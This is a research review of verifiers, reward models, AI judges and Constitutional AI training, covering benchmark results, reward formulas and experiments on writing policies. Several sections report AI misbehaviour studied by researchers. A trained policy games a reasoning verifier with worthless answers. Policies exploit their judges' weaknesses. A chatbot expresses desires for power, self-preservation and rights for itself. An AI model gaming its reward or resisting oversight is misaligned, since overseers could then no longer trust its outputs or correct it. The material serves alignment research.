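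*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared generative with scalar verification on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model wrote 32 solutions per problem. Majority voting got 66.6 percent of the problems right, while picking the solution with the highest scalar score got 60.8 percent. The best combination of voting and scalar scores got 69.1 percent.

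One way to combine them is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose three of five solutions to Tim's problem give $34 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while the other two give $42 and score 0.9 and 0.4. Picking the highest-scoring solution gives $42, but the weighted vote gives $34, because the scores total 1.6 for $34 and 1.3 for $42.

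The scalar verifier scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds. Heimdall, the generative verifier, took 3,424 seconds to check each solution twice, more than double the time spent generating the solutions. With 13.8 minutes per problem, voting with scalar scores beat Heimdall by 15.3 percent. It stayed ahead at every time limit under 22.5 minutes, and Heimdall did better with more time. Heimdall has 32 billion parameters and the scalar verifier has 1.5 billion, so part of the difference in speed comes from model size rather than from generating text.

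Lee and colleagues removed that difference by building both kinds of verifier from the same models. The scalar verifier took 0.0005 seconds per solution. The generative one, which wrote ten rationales per solution, took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long. The generative verifier of whole solutions gave the most consistent improvement across the 14 subjects. It also needed less training data. When each verifier was trained on one subject instead of all 14, the generative ones lost little accuracy, while the scalar ones lost a lot.

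The gain from a verifier also depends on the model whose solutions it checks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the largest gains for weak to medium models, whose errors are easier to detect. A strong verifier's advantage over a weak one shrinks when the solutions come from strong models.

Majority voting is a strong alternative to a verifier only because correct solutions end in the same number. A hundred replies to the user whose friend wrote a dull novel would all differ, so developers couldn't count matching answers. They would need some kind of judge to compare or group the replies, and voting would lose its advantage of using little compute.

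### Reference answers in other subjects

The verifiers described so far judged solutions without seeing the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, developers often have the correct answer to every training problem, so the verifier only has to check whether the model's answer matches it. Simple rules can compare two numbers, but they may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested widely used rules on mathematics problems. Almost every answer the rules accepted was correct, but they rejected about 14 percent of correct answers.

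A language model can make this comparison more flexibly. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, trained verifiers to do this on answers to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. The verifiers were more than 95 percent accurate, including on datasets not used in training. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, looked at harder answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They collected 168 cases where a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and people judged o3 correct in 158.

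Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, extended the method to college exam questions in medicine, law, economics and other subjects, with answers written by experts. By their count, rules could check only 45.4 percent of these questions. Their verifier reads the expert's answer and the end of the model's response, then outputs 1 or 0 without writing a rationale. The probability of that token sets the reward. They trained the 7-billion-parameter verifier on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times larger.

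They compared the verdicts of two large models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, to see whether such verdicts are reliable. Agreement on the exam questions was above 0.88 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with people, because two models can agree when both learned the same mistake from similar text. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on 1,000 answers in mathematics and science and found agreement of 0.93.

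*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer according to how probable it makes the reference answer, instead of asking for a verdict. For example, after a model has written "180 minutes", "3 hours" should become a likely answer to the same question.

A bare verdict works well in these systems because the hard part, finding the right answer, is already done. Having the verifier write out its reasoning may even be a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues trained a verifier to do this, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. But when they used it to reward another model, that model learned to produce worthless answers that the verifier accepted. A version of xVerify that gives its verdict directly stayed reliable throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a written rationale gives a misleading answer more chances to influence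 the verdict.

### Finding errors in the prior

Huang and colleagues noticed the failure because they checked correctness separately and saw the share of correct answers fall as the rewards rose. An answer key also lets developers discard training rationales that reach a wrong verdict, however plausible they sound. Pretraining may have biased the model toward accepting confident, well-formatted solutions. If so, that bias leads to wrong verdicts on some problems, and filtering against the answer key removes those examples.

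Some habits concern what counts as the same answer. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, whose equivalence depends on the question and how it is marked. Their system looks for errors that a verifier makes repeatedly and writes a rule to correct each one. It adopts the rule only if replaying earlier cases turns up no new errors. People can read and edit the rules, which are written as code or as instructions in the prompt.

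This protection depends on the reference answers being correct. Aggarwal and colleagues needed answers to almost 250,000 problems that a language model had generated. They had a model solve each problem eight times and took an answer as the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it. This removes occasional errors, but if the model makes the same mistake in five attempts, the mistake becomes the reference answer. Later filtering would discard the rationales that get the problem right.

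For the friend's novel, a developer could replace the answer key with a labeller's choice. If the labeller prefers the gentle truth, the filter would keep rationales that favour honesty and discard those that favour the white lie, even if the discarded ones contain no false statement. This would teach the verifier to argue for the labeller's view. The developer may want that, but passing the filter doesn't show that the view is right, or that a rationale gives the labeller's reasons rather than ones the model absorbed in pretraining.

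Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, look for something checkable in open-ended writing. They reward a response for containing the key concepts of a high-quality reference response, such as keywords, and for matching its style. This might work for an explanation of photosynthesis, where a good answer has to mention light and carbon dioxide. It might not distinguish a gentle truth about a friend's novel from a white lie, because both could mention the five years of work, the best chapter and the friend's feelings in a warm tone.

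## Reward models that judge preferences in text

When a request has no reference answer, developers train and test a judge on recorded preferences, so an error means only that the judge's choice differed from the labeler's.

### What labels add to an untrained judge

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built several judges from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained the judges on UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs of responses to general requests, and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on RewardBench. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels. The test on held-out UltraFeedback pairs therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

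Without any training, the model judged poorly when it answered with only a letter. It agreed with 52.25 percent of the UltraFeedback labels, where guessing would give 50, and with 60.60 percent on RewardBench. When Mahan and colleagues asked for an explanation first and took the majority verdict of 32 attempts, agreement rose to 67.75 and 75.18 percent. The vote probably accounts for little of this gain, since it added only 1.6 and 3.8 points when they measured its effect. The model evidently had information about good responses that it could use only when it wrote out an explanation.

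They then trained a scalar head, a verdict token and three judges that give reasons. The reasoning judges borrow from a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which a model learns from its own rationales:

- STaR-SFT keeps the rationales that reached the labelled verdict and fine-tunes the model on them.
- STaR-DPO also uses the failures. Training makes rationales that reached the labelled verdict more probable relative to those that didn't.
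- The Rationalizer learns from explanations that a model wrote after being told which response had won.

| Judge | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, letter only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Scalar head | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Trained verdict token | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Rationalizer | 73.2 | 69.5 |

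On familiar pairs, the scalar head, the verdict token and the best reasoning judge were about equally accurate. They differed on RewardBench, where much of the accuracy was already present in the base model. Mahan and colleagues also give a higher figure, 77.8 percent, for the untrained judge with reasons. After training on 61,000 labels, the verdict token scored about one point above that figure and STaR-DPO about four. The largest difference was in the safety category, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0 percent and the best judge without reasoning scored 81.8.

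The Rationalizer did worse on RewardBench than the untrained judge. Over three rounds of training, its RewardBench score fell from 75.8 to 71.9 and then 69.5, while its accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed at about 73. Mahan and colleagues suspect that its training rationales differ from what the model would write by itself, so it uses other reasoning on new tasks. Training on rationales written to justify a known verdict may also teach the model little about how to reach one.

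In one of their examples, training corrected the judge's habit of favoring detail. A user asks for the names of two species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose B, citing its greater detail under one criterion after another. STaR-DPO also noted that A lacked detail, but then noted that the user had asked for two species and B named three, and it chose A. The prompt may have contributed to the first verdict, because it listed depth and level of detail as factors to consider.

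Training can also make a judge worse than its base model. In a second experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained judges on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs, the scalar head and the verdict token reached about 94 percent, and STaR-DPO reached 90.2. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, STaR-DPO scored 87.2 percent and the untrained judge 76.6, but the verdict token scored 70.8 and the scalar head did worse than guessing.

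A score below chance suggests that the scalar head had learned a cue that favors the wrong response in the new data. The cue may be formatting. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred solutions put the answer in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that scores one layout higher could gain or lose many points on these pairs without judging the mathematics.

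### Reasons from a model that reasons poorly

Asking for reasons helps only if the base model can produce useful ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected about 40,000 comparisons from human annotators, many of them specialists in science, programming or a particular language. They used these to train scalar and generative reward models. The generative model writes an analysis, then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to the annotators' numbers:

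$$R = -|p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

*p* is the model's number, *g* is the annotators' number, and the subscripts stand for the first response, the second response and the ranking. If the annotators gave the responses 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model gives them 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, the model's reward is −2. An answer in the wrong format loses 100 points.

This recipe failed when training started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but worked when it started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a shrunken version of the same model with further training on reasoning tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on two benchmarks after training on all the comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in length and formatting, and JudgeBench tests whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones on hard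 questions.

| Reward model | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | Ordinary 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative | Ordinary 70B | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative | Reasoning 49B | 82.7 | 75.1 |

When the ordinary model wrote an analysis first, it did worse than with a scalar head, and on JudgeBench it did little better than guessing. The ordinary and reasoning models share most of their pretraining, so the reasoning model's advantage probably comes from its later training on reasoning. That advantage came mostly in subjects that require working something out, such as mathematics, where accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 70.8 to 91.4 percent. In safety, the ordinary model scored 91.4 percent and the reasoning model 90.6, apparently because the ordinary model's knowledge was enough to recognise an unsafe response.

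A reasoning model isn't always necessary. Mahan and colleagues got good results from an ordinary model with only 8 billion parameters, though they used a different training method and an easier benchmark.

The gain over scalar heads also required far more computation. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues chose the best training subset for each benchmark, generative models scored 84.2 on RM-Bench and 75.1 on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 for scalar models. Training on the full dataset took 3,264 node-hours for the generative model and 30 for the scalar one, and each generative judgment took over a hundred times as much computation as a scalar one.

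### Using the judges to train writers

All these tests use fixed pairs of responses, but in reinforcement learning the model being trained (the "policy") changes its responses to suit the judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested the same judges in both situations, using short stories.

Gold is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. In each pair, the story with more votes counted as the better one. Gold agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. It gives its verdict without writing reasons, and it served as the reference for the rest of the study.

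Gold then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. Two kinds of smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned Gold's preferences from these labels. Answer-only judges learned by ordinary fine-tuning to predict the letter of the preferred story. Reasoning judges learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The judge wrote eight critiques of each pair, and training reinforced those that ended in the right verdict.

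Next, each judge supplied the preferences for training a policy with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair is dropped. Otherwise, training makes the preferred story more probable relative to the other. The policy then writes new stories for the next step, so the judge's earlier verdicts shape the text it compares later.

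Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues saved stories from the policy and had Gold compare them with stories from other policies and stages of training. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

On the fixed pairs of human stories, reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges at every size. Their accuracy depended heavily on the training method. An untrained reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 60.0 percent accurate. Accuracy was 60.7 percent after training on its own successful rationales, 64.7 percent after training to copy a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2 percent after training with GRPO. Mahan and colleagues had also found that a judge barely improves when trained only on its own successes.

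The two kinds of judge usually ranked in the reverse order when they were used to train policies. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo and the one trained by the reasoning judge at 803. That 158-point gap means Gold would pick the first policy's story about 71 percent of the time. Before the judges were trained on Gold's labels, the reasoning judge was the better trainer, and its policy reached 542, compared with 476 for the answer-only judge's policy.

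Raychev and colleagues ran this comparison for eight combinations of sizes. The ratings below come from a separate calculation that includes all eight, so the gap for the 4-billion pair differs slightly from the one above. A positive gap favours the answer-only judge.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
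| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges won seven of the eight combinations, and five of those gaps are clearly above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which comparisons Gold happened to make. Each combination had a single training run per judge, so it is unknown how much the ratings would vary across repeated runs.

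The policies trained by reasoning judges also tended to get worse after their peak. In the 4-billion pair, the policy's rating under Gold fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating under the judge training it rose from 1808 to 1971. By the end, the untrained reasoning judge's policy had a higher Gold rating, at 542. Across the eight combinations, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. Larger policies declined sooner under the 4-billion reasoning judge. The 8-billion policy peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

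More training on Gold's labels could make a reasoning judge worse at training policies. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge at several stages and used each version to train a policy. The judge was 79.2 percent accurate after 250 steps and 82.3 percent accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Larger judges usually helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion answer-only judge with a 14-billion one raised the peak from 1488 to 1719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

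### What else could explain the reversal

The two kinds of judge also differ in how they were trained. The answer-only judges learned the verdict directly through fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded the final letter and left the reasoning unsupervised. The reasoning judges may have learned arguments that lead to Gold's verdict on Reddit stories but mislead elsewhere. Separating the effect of writing reasons from the effect of the training method would require training both kinds of judge the same way.

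Another problem is that Gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model. If fine-tuned judges revert to their original preferences when a text looks unfamiliar, Gold and the answer-only judges might revert to similar ones. Gold would then give high ratings to policies trained by judges that share its prior. The reasoning judges' higher static accuracy, measured by agreement with Gold on human stories, doesn't rule this out, because a shared prior could still matter once the policies wrote stories unlike those in the training data.

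Raychev and colleagues did one small check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated stages of 4-billion-parameter policies and preferred the answer-only side in 42, made up of 17 of the 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. Overall, this is close to an even split, with an interval from 41.7 to 63.1 percent. This judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so even a clear win would not have settled the question of shared priors. No people rated the policies' stories.

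A high rating from Gold doesn't guarantee good writing either. In the 4-billion pair, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only judge's best-rated policy began with the same line. This repetition would bother someone who read ten of the stories, but Gold compares only two at a time and has no way to penalise it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead a developer choosing a judge for training. It is much weaker evidence that writing reasons makes a judge worse for training, or that people would prefer stories from models trained with answer-only judges.

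### Turning verdicts into rewards

DPO can use a verdict directly because it requires only a preference between two responses, but GRPO and similar methods need a number for each response. As described earlier, once a judge has written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict token is nearly always close to zero or one, which makes it a poor reward. This problem can't explain the result with the stories, because those policies learned from the verdicts themselves, but it affects many other uses of generative judges.

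GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a judge compares four responses with a reference response and prefers each with probability 0.999, 0.998, 0.995 and 0.010. After this adjustment, the rewards are 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73. Training pushes the policy away from the last response but hardly distinguishes the other three. If the judge instead compares the four with one another, and they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, the adjusted rewards are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the policy learns to prefer the first response to the third. But the wins are evenly spaced even if the first two responses are almost equally good.

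Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who proposed counting wins, also tested a version that needs less computation. The judge compares each response with a small set of "anchor" responses from a fixed model, rather than with the other responses, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats. Because the anchors don't change as the policy improves, they give a steadier standard. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and 256 were no better, perhaps because many of them were alike.

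The rise from 35.8 to 41.3 percent on AlpacaEval2 came in three steps. Counting wins among the responses raised the score to 38.7 percent, counting wins against anchors raised it to 39.4, and taking the majority of eight verdicts for each anchor comparison added the rest. Keeping the verdict probability as the reward but omitting the written reasons gave 35.1 percent, and a scalar reward model of the same size gave 33.2.

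Repeated verdicts also help resolve contradictions. Suppose a judge prefers A to B by eight votes to none, B to C by seven to one, and C to A by five to three. No ranking can satisfy all three. The method accepts the most lopsided results first and drops the verdict for C over A, which had the least support, leaving the ranking A, B, C.

Other designs combine quick verdicts and written reasons in one model. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* first predicts A or B as a single token, a step trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. If the two letters have similar probabilities and other tokens also look plausible, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasons before deciding. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6 percent across three benchmarks with quick verdicts alone and 84.2 percent when it always wrote out its reasons. The hybrid averaged 84.3 percent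 and generated 22.5 percent fewer tokens than the version that always wrote reasons.

A judge makes different mistakes when it writes out its reasons than when it gives a quick verdict. On JudgeBench, writing reasons changed a wrong verdict to a correct one on 25.7 percent of pairs, but changed a correct verdict to a wrong one on 18.1 percent. This supports the idea that reasoning can sometimes mislead a judge, although here an answer key defines the errors.

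The hybrid writes out reasons only when its quick verdict is uncertain. It accepted the quick verdict on 5,687 of 14,632 test cases, and 214 of those verdicts were wrong. Such errors are rare on these benchmarks, but they could matter more in value judgments. If pretraining left the model highly confident that a white lie about a friend's novel is kind, the hybrid would choose the white lie without writing out the argument for honesty. Its main tests used fixed pairs, so they don't show how well it would train a policy.

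### Accuracy and the direction of errors

Scalar reward models show a similar gap between judging and training. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used three of them to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which initially scored 62.4 on the chatbot benchmark Arena Hard.

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on multilingual comparisons | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| Trained on English comparisons | 79.9 | 87.0 |
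| Older model for comparison | 70.7 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest static accuracy produced the weakest policy. The runs used different prompts and lasted from 90 to 430 steps, which might partly explain this. But the English reward model was also much more sensitive to length, which may have helped on a benchmark graded by a language model.

Raychev and colleagues explain with a short calculation why accuracy guarantees so little. For a pair of stories, let Δ measure how much the policy has come to favour the better one, compared with the model it started from. A correct verdict gives the DPO loss −log σ(βΔ), and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ), where β is a constant. The gradients of the two losses, which determine how training changes the policy, differ by

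$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\, \nabla \Delta$$

The effect of an error therefore depends on ∇Δ, which is different for every pair. Suppose two judges each have a static accuracy of 80 percent, so each is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs. The first makes unrelated mistakes, which push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out. The second is wrong whenever the worse story opens with a dream. All 20 of its mistakes push the policy in the same direction, so it soon learns to open most of its stories with dreams.

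Errors from a pretraining prior are likely to be of the second kind. A preference for detail, a stock phrase or a particular moral outlook affects many verdicts in the same direction. On a fixed test, it lowers the judge's score by a few points at most, and not at all if the labellers share it. During training, however, the policy can produce as much of the favoured feature as the judge will reward.

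High static accuracy shows that the base model and the labels together predict the labellers' choices on text like the test pairs. Results on unfamiliar benchmarks, such as STaR-DPO's on RewardBench, show that some of this knowledge carries over to other subjects. But neither kind of test uses responses that a policy has optimised for the judge, so neither shows what the judge would prefer in such text. That text may be very different from anything the labels covered, which is where the prior most influences the verdict.

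Raychev and colleagues suggest testing whether judges fall back on their priors by comparing Gold with the Qwen3 model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. If the two models agree more as training continues, Gold's fine-tuning is influencing its judgments less and the prior is influencing them more. Researchers would still need people to read the stories to learn whether they had become worse.

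## Critique and training from a written constitution

Developers can also replace many of the recorded preferences with a page of written instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harm without human labels identifying harmful responses. People supplied 16 short principles, some worked examples and separate labels for helpfulness. A language model applied the principles, first by rewriting its own responses and then by choosing between pairs of responses.

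### Critique and revision

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which therefore helps with harmful requests too. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The model is then told to identify ways its response is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the response without the harmful content, it advises against hacking. The model does each step by continuing a text, which is what it learned to do in pretraining.

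Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for every round. They then took a model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses. The critiques weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the model learned to give the revised kind of response straight away.

The first round of critique and revision usually removed most of the harm. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the first revision replaced tips on shoplifting with a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique called that response perfect, and the third recommended condemning theft more strongly. The fourth said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, and the final revision no longer called theft illegal. The user hadn't mentioned children, but the principle drawn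 for that round may have mentioned them.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. Adding more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. An instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough, because the model could already recognise that content.

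### From a principle to a preference label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually with pretraining only, reads the conversation, one principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The text ends with "The answer is:", and the developer reads the log-probabilities of the two letters. If these are −1.2 for A and −2.3 for B, the label for A is

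$$\frac{e^{-1.2}}{e^{-1.2} + e^{-2.3}} = \frac{0.301}{0.301 + 0.100} = 0.75$$

The two letters share only about 40 percent of the probability, and dividing by their sum discards the rest. The label then trains a preference model, which is a reward model that gives each response a number. The loss has the same form as GRAM's label smoothing, with a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. If *d* is the model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) is 0.75, which makes *d* equal to 1.1, the difference between the two log-probabilities. The preference model therefore learns to reproduce the feedback model's log-odds for A over B. Through its labels, a reward model with a scalar output can thus acquire another model's pretraining prior in addition to the one from its own pretraining. It can also acquire any bias the feedback model has towards the first option.

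These graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the feedback model is fairly well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 0.75, it tends to be right about three quarters of the time.

Having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing pushed the probability of each answer letter close to 0 or 1, as happens with other judges that write out their reasons. Training on these probabilities as labels led the chatbot to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Fitting a label of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6, while 0.6 requires only 0.41. However, with these limits, a slightly worse response and an appalling one can produce the same label.

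Each comparison is labeled under one principle drawn at random. The preference model averages over the principles during training, because it has to fit labels made under all of them. Suppose that, on pairs like the two replies about the friend's dull novel, the gentle truth gets a label of 0.9 under a principle about honesty and 0.4 under one about politeness. If the developer draws both equally often, the best single prediction is 0.65. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the preference model more robust than using one for every label.

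The mix of principles also determines how much each value counts. *C3AI* (2025) describes a selection method that cut a set of 58 Anthropic principles to 15 for training. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity, so a developer who sampled them evenly would base over a quarter of the labels on it.

Crowdworkers found the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers had instructions to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the chatbot added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful prompts. Even a small preference for comforting language in the labels could cause this.

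### A principle as a pointer

The principle "Choose the less harmful reply" doesn't specify which acts harm whom, yet a feedback model used a handful of such sentences to label more than 180,000 comparisons. Most of the content of those judgments had to come from what the model already associated with the word "harmful". The principle refers to those associations but doesn't contain them.

A written principle is useful only if the model has the concept it refers to. Bai and colleagues tested whether models have such concepts, using 438 pairs of responses that differed in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Models that had only been pretrained picked the better response in a multiple-choice format, and their accuracy rose with size and when they reasoned in writing. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand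 human labels.

A principle can also refer to several concepts at once. Under one of the 16, the model chooses the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In the example of the friend's novel, "ethical" may favour the gentle truth while "polite" favours the white lie. The principle doesn't rank these traits, so the verdict depends on how the model weighs the words.

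Sometimes the wording of a principle can't explain the verdict at all. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks about the most effective bank robbers who got away. One response declines because the question would take an immense amount of research. The other calls bank robbery a serious crime that nobody should celebrate. GPT-4o compared them for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias and chose the first. Neither response is racist or sexist, so GPT-4o must have relied on some other idea of harm, learned in pretraining or later training.

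### One general principle against many specific ones

If principles work mostly by pointing to concepts, a vague principle should work nearly as well as a detailed one when the model clearly understands the concept. Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) on five traits that a chatbot might express: desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a preference for risk, and insistence on its own identity.

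The specific version had four principles for each trait, while the general version had nine wordings of one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". A 175-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained labelled the same pairs of responses under each version, and each set of labels was used to train a preference model of the same size. Any systematic difference between the two preference models should therefore come from the principles. Another preference model was trained using the general principles on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

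In the tests, the preference models scored a harmless and a risky answer to each question. One question was whether the chatbot would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. On some traits, the general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones. It did worst on insistence on self-identity, where its preference model favoured the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection with the good of humanity. A principle that works as a pointer should fail here, because the feedback model has little reason to link "the good of humanity" to insistence on self-identity.

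The general principle also worked on ordinary harmful content, such as toxic or unethical advice. The preference model trained on the wider range of questions identified the less harmful response more often than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 pairs of responses on which four crowdworkers had agreed.

The general principle is more specific than its summary suggests, because three of its nine wordings mention the AI's own interests or desires, for example by asking which response puts the good of humanity above them. The trait tests measure something similar, and the training questions were also about such traits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a broad description can replace a list of detailed ones than that a model can work out the whole list from the word "good".

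The general principle worked on the traits only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, with a large improvement between 52 and 175 billion. The feedback model had 175 billion parameters throughout, so the result concerns how large a preference model must be to learn from the labels and leaves open how large a model must be to interpret the principle.

Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots against these preference models. When they added human helpfulness labels, crowdworkers found the chatbot trained on the general principle about as helpful as one trained on the original constitution, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it said it did not, while the chatbot trained on the original constitution claimed "some basic rights" for AI systems.

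The new chatbot also declined to say whether a country should welcome immigrants, saying that people should decide such questions. None of the nine wordings includes an instruction to stay neutral on politics, so that reading of "best for humanity" came from the feedback model, the responses it compared or the chatbot's earlier training.

Kundu and colleagues call this reliance on the model's interpretation a "potentially huge problem". They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the distribution of the pretraining data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that developers may find it hard to detect the resulting bias before they deploy the model.

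More detailed text may reduce the room for interpretation. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses legal norms for critique and revision and compares the results with Constitutional AI, without fine-tuning. In one comparison, a language model judged 96.4 percent of responses successful with the legal norms and 85.5 percent with Constitutional AI. Across the comparisons, the legal version alone succeeded about 1.5 to 4.5 times as often as the constitutional version alone. A legal norm can describe conduct more specifically than the word "harmful" does. The interpretation of legal terms also depends on the model's training data, but courts and commentators have written at length about what those terms mean.

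### The same method on small models

A principle should have different effects in models that learned different things. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) edited four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to suppress refusals, so that any improvement would come from critique and revision. They then gave the models 90 harmful prompts. The table compares the edited models' percent accuracy on two tests of moral judgment with how much self-critique reduced harm.

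| Edited model | Is this action wrong? (yes or no) | Ethics (multiple choice) | Harm reduction from self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4 | 80.9 | Large |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B version | 56.2 | 67.7 | Largest |
| Gemma-2 9B | 71.8 | 81.1 | Limited |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.7 | 77.4 | Limited |

The DeepSeek model had the lowest score on the ethics questions but benefited most from critique. Gemma had the highest score on both tests, yet its critiques often missed the harm. Some critiques by Gemma and Qwen even suggested improvements to the harmful response. A model can evidently have the relevant knowledge but not use it when asked for an open-ended critique.

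Qwen's answers also depended on the form of the question. After the edit, it almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong, although it could still classify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Llama often recognised the harm but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

The results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The edit damaged Gemma and Qwen more than the two Llama-based models, which share a pretrained base but differ in their later training. The DeepSeek version of Llama learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, which may explain why it did better than ordinary Llama.

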